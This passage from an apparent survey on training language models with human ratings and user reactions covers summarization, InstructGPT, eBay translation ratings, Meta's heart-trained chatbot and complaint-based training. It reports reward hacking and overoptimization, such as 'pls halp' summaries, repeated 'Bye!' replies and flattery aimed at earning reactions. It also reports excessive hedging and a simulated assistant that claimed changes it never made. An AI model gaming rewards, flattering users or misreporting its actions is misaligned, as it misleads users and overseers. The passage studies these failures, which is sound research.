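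Stiennon and colleagues also did not compare ratings with purpose-written summaries at equal cost. The ratings took thousands of hours of work, and the researchers say that paying for as many hours of careful summary writing would have been too expensive. Their experiment shows that carefully collected ratings can beat references found on the internet, but not whether they beat references that skilled people write for the purpose.

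Leaving out the less reliable raters didn't make their reward model more accurate, and neither did leaving out low-confidence choices. This smaller finding agrees with the translation study.

### When more training made summaries worse

A reward model only estimates what people like, so Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against one. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties against an earlier version of the smaller reward model, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. At first the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. With further optimization, the predicted scores kept rising while raters liked the summaries less and less. Eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries, an effect called *overoptimization*.

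An overoptimized policy began its summary of a 28-year-old man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It also used "stubbornly postponees" to describe a landlord who hadn't fixed a fridge, and several summaries ended with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

Tests of the final reward models suggest that the begging came from their training data. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the altered version about two times in three, and the larger one only a quarter of the time. More than half of the training posts came from a forum about relationships, where people usually want advice, so the smaller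 model had probably learned that good summaries end with a plea.

The gymnastics policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the original model. If that is spread over 48 word fragments, the maximum length of a summary, each fragment was on average about 180 times as likely as under the original model (e^(250/48) ≈ 180). The successful 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 14, or a factor of about 1.3 per fragment.

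Ordinary random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose each predicted score is the summary's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing summaries with high scores then selects equally for quality and for errors that raise the score, so only half of the apparent improvement is real, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must get larger as the summaries get more unusual. We should expect this, because the reward model wasn't trained on ratings of such summaries.

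The same problem occurs with automatic scores. Stiennon and colleagues also tried *best-of-N*, which generates N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. This method changes the output only slightly, since its KL divergence from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for 64 summaries. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts words shared with a reference. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

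In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect more precisely by using a large reward model in place of people, so that they could score as many answers as they liked. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the true score approximately followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and the second at ln d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement before the decline. A developer can't read α and β off the reward model's own scores, though, and has to keep asking people about the latest outputs.

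### Following instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same procedure to GPT-3, using requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models and others that contractors wrote. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to 13,000 requests and ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, and the rater has to read the request only once. Because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted when it trained on them as separate examples, so the researchers processed all the pairs from a request together.

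Raters preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. More informatively, they preferred it 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on the contractors' example answers. As with the summaries, this comparison isn't equal, because InstructGPT's training used more human work. A second group of raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

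Here too, the instructions to raters affected the model's answers. They encouraged raters to reward humility, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged excessively. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it answered that too many factors were involved to predict accurately. It also accepted a false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and listed several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few questions with false premises.

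Assistants like this now handle summarization and many other tasks that once had separate systems. Their developers still use example answers and human preferences, but now combine them with automatic checks and judgements by other models.

### Database queries and questions about a text

A rater who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts. Lawrence and Riezler (2018) studied *semantic parsing*, here the task of turning a question about a map into a database query, in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*. Few people know the query language, and checking the results is impractical when the database lists 951 hotels in Paris. A program therefore converted each query into simple statements, such as that the town is Paris, and users marked each statement right or wrong, which took an average of 16.4 seconds per query.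 Each mark applied to particular words in the query, so the parser could learn from the correct parts of a wrong query.

Users checked queries for 1,000 questions. According to a companion paper, *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018), they marked every statement correct for 531 of them. Learning from the whole log worked significantly better than treating those 531 as references and discarding the rest. With a larger log of simulated feedback, the parser gained 7.45 points on F1, a measure of answer accuracy from 0 to 100.

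The log contained only the parser's top choice for each question, so this is evidence from real people that such a log can be good enough to learn from. Lawrence and Riezler also had to change self-normalization, which divides by the total weight of the log. Neural networks train on small batches, and recomputing the total for every batch would be far too slow, so they used a total from a slightly older copy of the model and refreshed it from time to time. Today, a developer would more often run the query and compare its result with a known answer, as in the database experiments with faulty answer keys.

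In 2023, Gao, Chen and colleagues studied a system that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. Users asked their own questions and marked the answers correct, partly correct or wrong, and the researchers retrained the system after each round. The system improved over thousands of interactions, even when it had to adapt to a new kind of text. Users could see the passage, so they could check the answers against it.

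### Captions, pictures and music

Companies often pay people to rate image captions but use only the average rating, to compare models. Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, used the individual ratings to train a model. Although the ratings were several orders of magnitude fewer than the captions in the original training data, training on them improved captions for new images. A different group of people judged the improvement, and a side-by-side comparison on several criteria confirmed it. Their judgments are better evidence than a test by the raters who supplied the training data.

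In a 2023 image-generation study, Lee and colleagues asked people whether pictures matched their descriptions. After training on the answers, the image generator Stable Diffusion got colours, backgrounds and numbers of objects right more often, but its pictures looked slightly worse. Later that year, Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to image models and trained one on 851,000 pairwise preferences. Raters preferred its pictures to the original model's. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, can train on scores from a model of people's preferences or from programs that count objects and read text in the picture.

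A request for music has even less of a right answer. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) note that "upbeat workout music" could mean a retro guitar solo or technopop. They trained Google's MusicLM in two ways. In the first, recruited raters scored clips from 1 to 5 on sound quality only, and a model learned to predict those scores. An automatic measure checked whether the music matched the description. Excluding ties, listeners preferred the result to the original model's music 83% of the time.

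In the second method, the raters were not recruited but were members of the public who used MusicLM through a website, heard two clips for each request and could give one a trophy. A reward model trained on 300,000 of these preferences predicted users' choices only 60% of the time, and the researchers agreed with the users no more often. Even so, listeners preferred music from the model trained with this reward model to the original model's 74% of the time. Noisy ratings can evidently be enough if there are many of them and their errors aren't all in the same direction. Combining the two methods worked best.

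*Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) still presents MusicRL as one of the field's main approaches and cites its results as evidence that what listeners like depends on more than sound quality and how well the music matches the description.

| Task | Ratings | Compared with | Result | Usual practice in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 700 pairs per task | Training on the true reward | Nearly equal | Demonstrations |
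| Atari games | 5,500 pairs per game | Training on the game's score | Mixed | The game's score |
| Summaries (2019) | 60,000 choices among four | Training on references | Preferred, but mostly copied | General assistants |
| Summaries (2020) | 64,832 pairs | Training on references | Better | General assistants |
| Instructions | Rankings for 33,000 requests | Training on example answers | Preferred 73% of the time | Ratings, automatic checks and AI judges |
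| Database queries | Marks on parts of 1,000 queries | Starting system | Better | Checking the query's result |
| Questions about a text | Thousands of three-level ratings | Starting system | Better | General assistants |
| Image captions | Far fewer than the training captions | Starting system | Better on new images | General models that accept images |
| Pictures | 851,000 pairs | Starting system | Preferred | Preference models and automatic checks |
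| Music | 300,000 pairs | Starting system | Preferred 74% of the time | Preference training |

### Which tasks suit ratings

Ratings are most useful when people can recognize a good answer that they couldn't produce, and the backflip is the extreme example. They are least useful for a question like the capital of Mongolia. Someone who knows the answer can write it down as quickly as they can rate one, and the written answer is more useful because it also gives the correct answer when the model's is wrong.

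Human ratings also help when many answers are acceptable, as with music, summaries and stories. A listener can approve of both a guitar solo and a technopop track, while a reference answer contains only one.

Above all, the rater has to be able to see what is wrong. A rater judging a caption has all the evidence on the screen. A summary is harder to judge because the rater has to read the post and then weigh one kind of fault against another. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' examples, a woman without a mother in her life dreads crying while she shops for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

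Raters can miss errors in answers about code. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what a list was for in a nine-line program that computes binomial coefficients. Its fluent, on-topic answer was that the list stores values "as the function iterates through the values of n and r", but n and r never change. The list holds one row of Pascal's triangle, which the program updates until it reaches row n. A rater has to trace the loop to notice the error, and few would do so for a program of several hundred lines.

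Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip specialist facts beyond their expertise. This is better than guessing, since raters who guess are likely to reward confidence and good presentation. But the model then gets no direct correction on the subjects where ordinary users are also least able to notice mistakes.

Tasks with many steps add another difficulty. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions before it reports back, and someone who reads only the report can't tell whether the agent did what it claimed. In the customer-service simulation, customers thanked the assistant for changes it had never made. Even an accurate rating of the final result doesn't show which action caused a failure.

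Breaking the work into parts can help, as it did with the map queries. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training other AI systems to help people evaluate difficult answers. But in mathematics and programming, developers found they often didn't need human raters.

### From ratings to automatic checks

A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run code on a set of tests. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model it had trained with rewards for correct answers and for using the right format, without first training it on worked solutions. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and each attempt's reward was compared with the average for that problem. Its score on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

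DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it found that a policy could exploit them in long training runs, and retraining them takes extra work. The gymnastics summaries illustrate the danger of such exploitation. Checking against a correct answer key gives no extra reward for long answers or pleas for advice, so training can continue for much longer before the reward stops tracking the goal. The checks also take little enough computation to run on millions of attempts, and they work on problems that most raters couldn't solve.

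This brings back part of the reference, since someone has to supply the answer or the tests, though not the full solution. The learner still gets only bandit feedback.

Automatic checks also have faults. Answer keys contain mistakes, and a policy can learn to trigger errors in a checker, as in the experiment where the word "python" earned a reward. A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning, and checks miss any quality they don't test. R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added written examples when training the full R1 model. It then used reward models trained on preferences to make R1's answers to general requests more helpful and less harmful.

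Developers now generally use automatic checks to train the model where a program can recognize success, and ratings for qualities such as tone, clarity and style. Google's 2026 translation models still learn from rewards based on human ratings, because no program can verify that a translation is good. Developers also use other AI models for many routine judgements, grading answers against written criteria. People still write many of those criteria, and they rate samples of answers to check that the AI models' grades match their own.

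## Logged star ratings from shoppers at eBay

Unlike most of the raters described so far, shoppers on eBay's Spanish site had no instructions and were not paid or recruited to rate carefully. The site showed them product titles that had been machine-translated from English. When a shopper hovered over a title, the original appeared with five stars and the words "rate this translation". In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues, two of them eBay employees, used a log of these ratings in the first attempt to improve a neural translation system with ratings from real users.

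The log covered 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. More than half of the titles (40,064) had an average of five stars. eBay supplied only the average for each title, as Kreutzer explains in her thesis, so the researchers couldn't standardize harsh raters' scores or drop careless raters.

### What a star might mean

To check the shoppers' ratings, three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Unlike the shoppers, they had written guidelines, which reserved four stars for translations that left nothing out and five for those that were also fluent. The annotators hardly agreed with one another (kappa 0.12), and their average ratings were almost uncorrelated with the shoppers' (Spearman correlation −0.05).

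The correlation is weaker evidence against the shoppers' ratings than it seems, because the annotators' ratings were so inconsistent that they would correlate poorly with anything. The annotators also didn't always follow their guidelines. One translation of a phone charger's title left out "Universal 4in1 Dual USB", but they still gave it an average rating of 4.33.

Three other annotators had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shopper ratings, again a balanced selection. This time, agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.45, and the majority accepted 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. For example, shoppers had given one star to the translated title for a packet of bean seeds, but the first group of annotators rated the same title 4.66.

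That pattern is worse for training than the 42.3% suggests. If one-star titles are translated about as well as five-star titles, a model can't learn anything about translation from the difference in ratings. That holds even though the annotators would probably accept a larger share of the full log, which is mostly five-star ratings.

Kreutzer and colleagues note that shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture, or how the purchase had gone instead of the translation. Some may have given false ratings on purpose. Those who did rate the translation may have cared about either its accuracy or its fluency, and many of the English titles were strings of keywords with no obvious correct translation. In a follow-up, Petrushkov and colleagues added that most users of machine translation aren't bilingual, so they can spot a severe error but can't reliably judge a whole sentence. In *Should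 I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat found that people who knew only one of the two languages made better decisions about sharing a translation if they also saw it translated back.

Shoppers' star ratings are a doubtful measure even of product quality. *Navigating by the stars* found that the Amazon product with the higher average rating did better in objective tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (CU Boulder, 2016). It also found that more expensive products had higher ratings.

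### Real stars and shuffled stars

Kreutzer and colleagues tried to improve a translation system that had been trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, including parliamentary proceedings and film subtitles but no product titles. They trained it on the log with self-normalization and with the doubly robust estimator, the offline methods that had worked in simulation. As a control, they shuffled the ratings so that each translation got another translation's stars. They then repeated the experiments on about 62,000 other eBay items, using sentence-level BLEU instead of stars.

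| Training | BLEU, shoppers' stars | BLEU, simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting system | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Self-normalization | 28.19 | 30.19 |
| Self-normalization, shuffled ratings | 28.19 | 28.20 |
| Doubly robust | 28.41 | 31.11 |

Training on real star ratings gave the same result as training on shuffled ones, and both scored slightly below the starting system. Translations from the doubly robust method needed 64 edits per 100 words to match the references, up from 58, though the method otherwise appears to have done no harm.

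The results in the simulated column make it hard to blame the methods or having only one logged translation per title, because the simulation shared both. One remaining difference is that the starting system wrote the logged translations in the simulation, while eBay's production system wrote the ones with star ratings.

The doubly robust method's reward model predicted the shoppers' stars poorly. On titles it hadn't trained on, its predictions correlated at 0.12 with the real stars, compared with 0.88 for simulated ratings. Training raised the predicted rating from 53.9 to 55.4 out of 100 but did not improve BLEU.

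Kreutzer tested the reward model by deliberately damaging translations. Putting the words in random order cut BLEU to 4.87 but lowered the predicted rating by only 0.6. Leaving the English title untranslated raised the prediction slightly, and an empty translation still received a predicted rating of 28.9. A translation model trained on this reward could therefore raise its predicted rating without translating any better.

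In a later paper, Kreutzer and colleagues attributed the failure to unreliable ratings. This could mean that shoppers rated carelessly, in which case more ratings would help, or that the ratings were invalid because shoppers were rating the products.

Comparing different shoppers' ratings of the same title could have helped to separate noise from invalidity. If shoppers agreed strongly with each other but disagreed with the annotators, that would point to invalid ratings. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, but the averages don't show whether those shoppers agreed. I lean towards thinking that invalidity was a large part of the problem, because the simulated learner of Nguyen and colleagues still improved a little with five times the normal human noise, although it had more than twice as many ratings to learn from.

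### The five-star titles

A simpler approach is to keep only the titles with five stars and treat their translations as references. Kreutzer and colleagues did this, training the system both to imitate those translations and to get high BLEU scores against them. The system reached 34.35 BLEU, a gain of six points.

They then trained on a random selection of the same size, ignoring the stars, and got 34.16. Training on every title in the log gave 34.47. The differences among the three results are not statistically significant, so the stars had no detectable benefit in this experiment.

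The gain came from the translations themselves. eBay's production system had been exposed to product titles and the starting system had not, so imitating any large sample of the production system's output taught the new system how such titles usually look in Spanish. In the random selection, 55% of the titles also had five stars, so training only on titles with low ratings would have been a better test.

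Without the random selection, the study could easily have credited star ratings with a six-point gain. The random rewards that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed a similar risk of misreading a gain. Gupta and Joshi reported a gain of 21.4 points from those rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones.

### Words from the shopper's query

eBay had another source of feedback that didn't ask shoppers for an opinion. When someone searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query.

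Kreutzer and colleagues assumed that a shopper would be happier with a title that used the shopper's own words. For a word w in the translated title and a query q, they defined

match(w, q) = 1 if q contains w, and 0 otherwise.

*Query recall* is the share of the query's words that also appear in the title. (The formula in the 2018 paper divides by the length of the title, an error Kreutzer corrects in her thesis.) One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that included "bicicleta" but had "cerradura", the word for a door lock, instead of "candado". One of the two query words matched, so recall was 0.5.

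The researchers discarded searches where the query was the same in both languages or where more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original log.

During training, the system produced five translations of each title and got a reward for individual words that matched the query. Near matches also counted, to allow for typing errors and different word endings. This rule could match unrelated short words, such as "casa" (house) and "caja" (box). The system also had to keep imitating the logged translations, because otherwise it would have learned to write only query words.

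| Training | BLEU | Edits per 100 words | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting system | 28.38 | 57.6 | 46.0% |
| Imitating the titles with stars, with a BLEU reward | 34.47 | 48.0 | 62.9% |
| Imitating the clicked titles, with a BLEU reward | 34.39 | 47.9 | 63.2% |
| Imitating the clicked titles, with the query reward | 34.52 | 46.9 | 68.1% |
| Imitating references, with a BLEU reward | 34.79 | 48.6 | 51.9% |

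The second-to-last line shows the study's main success. BLEU rose by six points and recall by 22, taking recall past the 65.3% of eBay's logged translations. But imitating the clicked titles with a different reward, sentence-level BLEU against the logged translations, had already produced nearly all of the BLEU gain and 17 of the 22 points of recall. (Imitation with no reward reached only 31.89 BLEU.) Switching to the query reward added 0.13 BLEU, which Kreutzer reports as not significant, and about five points of recall, which that reward was designed to raise. The small drop in edits is better evidence that the translations improved, because the system wasn't trained on that measure. The study had no control with shuffled queries.

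The examples suggest that the system picked up shoppers' vocabulary. It originally translated the "attachment" of a surgical drill as "adjuntos", the word for files attached to an email. Training on the clicked titles with the BLEU reward didn't correct this, but with the query reward the system wrote "accesorio". In a title for make-up brushes, it learned to write "brochas", as shoppers did, but translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charity or institution. In a title for men's and women's shoe boxes, it learned to use "para" (for) but left out the word for women.

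### A signal tied to the text

The query reward avoids the main weakness of star ratings. Someone who types "candado" is looking for a lock, and their opinion of the seller or the photograph can't change which word they typed. That opinion may affect whether they click, and so whether the example enters the log, but the score depends on the words.

This also means that the successful signal is only partly a rating. A query is a few words of Spanish that a shopper wrote to find a product, so it works like a fragment of a reference translation. A program can compare it with any translation of the title, even one no shopper has seen, whereas a star rating applies only to the translation the shopper saw. People had therefore supplied some of the right words, although Kreutzer and colleagues rightly stress that they used no human reference translations.

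Clicks can also be a valid reward if everything except the text stays the same. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta used old advertisements that had run with several texts but the same picture, title and target audience, so a difference in click rates between two versions was much more likely to come from the wording. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a language model that suggests advertising text.

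In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those using Meta's new model got click rates 6.7% higher than those using a model that had only imitated example advertisements (p = 0.03). Thousands of people might see the same text, so random reasons for clicking largely averaged out. Meta also had an easier target than eBay, because clicks were close to what its advertisers wanted, whereas a wrong translation can still attract clicks.

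Shoppers do respond to better translations. In a test on Alibaba's website, *Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation* (2024) compared two translation models, showing each user the output of only one. The improved model raised the value of sales on the Arabic site by 2.96%. eBay could have made its star ratings more informative with a similar test that randomly showed each shopper one of two translations of the same title. Opinions about the product would then have affected the ratings of both translations equally.

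The eBay results come from one company, one language pair and titles of about ten words, so they don't show that star ratings fail everywhere. Ratings of translated news articles, for example, wouldn't reflect annoyance with a purchase. The translation system was also a small recurrent network, a design that developers have since largely replaced. *Enhancing E-commerce Product Title Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* (2024) describes large language models as a workable alternative to separate systems for each language pair, though they still have trouble with product terminology. Such a model would probably gain less from imitating an old log, because it has already been trained on many product descriptions, but it would face the same problem with star ratings.

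eBay had switched off the star ratings by 2020, and the company was still working on how to ask its users for feedback in 2026, when it took part in Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*.

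## Logged reactions from users of chat assistants

eBay's shoppers may have been rating a product when the site asked them about a translation. In a chat assistant the model's writing is the product, so users' reactions should depend more on the answers. A few users tap a heart or a thumb. Many more complain or ask again in their next message, and programmers accept or reject the code that a model suggests.

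### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these reactions.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of first-day messages given hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

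Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million logged messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. In the raw log, a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time, so they raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users who left no heart had probably just not bothered to react.

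Given two new messages, the reward model identified the one that had received a heart about 85% of the time. Recognizing the topic could account for much of this accuracy, because hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship. Suppose 80% of hearts go to companionship chats, which make up 20% of all messages. A model that recognized only the topic, and guessed when both messages had the same topic, would be right 80% of the time.

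A second test is more convincing. The reward model scored ten earlier chat models on the same 10,000 prompts, so the topics were identical. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when Meta tested those models on real users. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

Meta then trained the chatbot on three combined rewards. Two came from helpfulness and safety reward models trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and the third was the predicted chance of a heart. For each prompt, the chatbot generated four answers, and Meta trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts.

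| | Weight on hearts: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate with real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row comes from a live test in which Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, and the other two versions received 1,097 and 1,280. The increase to 1,097 is barely significant (p = 0.03). That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts and give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

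The chatbot learned an unwanted habit of saying goodbye. Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so logged messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts replied "Bye!" and repeated it after each new message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

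The helpfulness score fell by 0.25, which implies that annotators would prefer the original version's answers about 56% of the time, since σ(0.25) ≈ 0.56. Han and colleagues describe this loss as 16%, but a percentage means little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The real loss could be larger, because the chatbot was trained to raise this same score. Either way, the paper's introduction overstates the result in claiming up to 28% more hearts with helpfulness and safety maintained.

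The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely add a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

### Why thumbs make a poor target

Another team at Meta decided against using such predictions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that plays characters for users to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions mostly agreed with annotators' preferences about which version was better, but the team found four biases that a policy could exploit.

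Users tend to give a thumbs up to a concrete answer, not to the clarifying question that came before it, so the model that predicts ratings scores a long answer higher than a question about what the user meant. Users also give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanks them and wishes them good night. Rewarding these messages encourages flattery, a problem that OpenAI had already found in ChatGPT.

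The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do well by recognizing the use and ignoring the quality of the answer. Finally, a user's mood carries over from earlier messages. Someone who has enjoyed the conversation so far may approve of a mediocre reply, and the predictor learns to track mood instead of the quality of the reply.

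The biases towards certain uses and moods make the predictor look more accurate than it is, but they cancel out if training compares answers to the same message. The biases towards farewells and long answers don't cancel, so the policy can learn to exploit them.

Nie and colleagues instead used the predictions to help rank candidate answers. A model wrote several answers to a real user's message. A reward model trained on annotators' comparisons scored each answer, and the predicted reactions served as additional scores. If the best answer scored high enough, the next version of the chatbot was trained to imitate it. This limits the damage from a biased predictor, because it can only affect the choice among a few answers the model had already written.

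Annotators' preferences didn't prevent overoptimization either. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored the twelfth version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, people used the new version about as regularly as before, but their total use fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far too many emojis. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% on the reward model and treats anything above 65% as a warning. This rule is easy to apply but is based on only a few versions.

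Bad habits can also come from sources other than the reward model. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so the emojis couldn't affect the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Complaints in the conversation

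A user who dislikes an answer can say so in the next message, and such implicit feedback is much more common than hearts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from the public collections LMSYS, where people mostly compare models, and WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased their requests, pointed out mistakes or asked for clarification.

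Users rarely praised the models, and their praise was sometimes undesirable as a reward for training. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

They therefore focused on complaints. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers. The table gives the results for WildChat on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for testing models, and WildBench has longer requests from real users.

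| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticized answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

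Using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, it also lowered both WildBench scores, and it improved MT-Bench results only for Vicuna. Much of the improvement over the starting models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, regardless of which requests were used. Similarly, most of the gain at eBay came from imitating the production system.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on artificial thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which left open how well it would work with real users' reactions. With approval and disapproval taken from real conversations, KTO improved Mistral considerably but Vicuna hardly at all. Mistral's gain may have come largely from imitating the GPT answers that users had praised. Training on the same answers with shuffled labels would show how much the users' reactions contributed.

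Complaints can mislead partly because they often add a requirement the user hadn't stated. Someone might request a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first message with a vegan recipe learns to add requirements of its own. Liu and colleagues suggest that this does more harm on WildBench, where the requests are already detailed.

Some of the noise also came from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to detect feedback. In the fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback.

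### Whether AI judges miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback does improve revised answers, but that the AI models used as judges fail to detect the improvement. They asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. Another model with access to the feedback checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. A judge without access to the feedback then chose the better of the two revisions.

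They did this for 1,000 real complaints and for 2,000 answers with planted errors. One kind of planted error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account.

| | Planted errors, large model | Planted errors, small model | Real complaints, large model | Real complaints, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without feedback | 86% | 49% | 70% | 26% |
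| Fixed with feedback | 96% | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the fixed answer when only feedback led to a fix | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

The planted errors are good evidence that AI judges miss real corrections. The judge chose the original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time, so it could detect most of these errors when nothing else differed. It often missed them when the two answers also differed in style, and revisions written without feedback contained relatively more style changes. When people checked a sample of the verdicts on whether an error had been fixed, agreement was high (kappa 0.81).

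For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so it is much less certain that the "fixed" answers were better. The checker and the judge also applied different criteria. In the pasta example, the checker would approve a vegan recipe, but a judge given only the first request would have no basis for preferring one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such personal preferences, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of its decisions. The filter's mistakes could explain some of the judge's apparent errors. The rise from 70% to 89% also partly reflects the model's ability to follow instructions, since the feedback it received included what the checker would look for.

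Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions correctly 88% of the time when that model could fix the error unaided, but 72% of the time when it needed feedback. This makes the problem with judges more worrying, because a developer whose judge is about as capable as the model in training will tend to undervalue the feedback that adds most to what the model already knows.

Disagreement between human evaluators can also hide how much a model has learned. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons by annotators who often disagreed. Its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 60.2% on test pairs labelled by one randomly chosen annotator, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

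Still, biased judging probably doesn't explain all of Liu and colleagues' results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks with the same instructions, but the scores rose on one and fell on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model. They showed that feedback helps correct the answer it refers to, which is easier than improving answers to new requests.

Their experiment also gives a rough idea of how much less useful a thumbs down is than a written explanation. The fix rate rose by 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one when the user explained how to correct a planted error, compared with 3 and 10 when the user said only that the answer was wrong.

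### Deciding what a complaint should change

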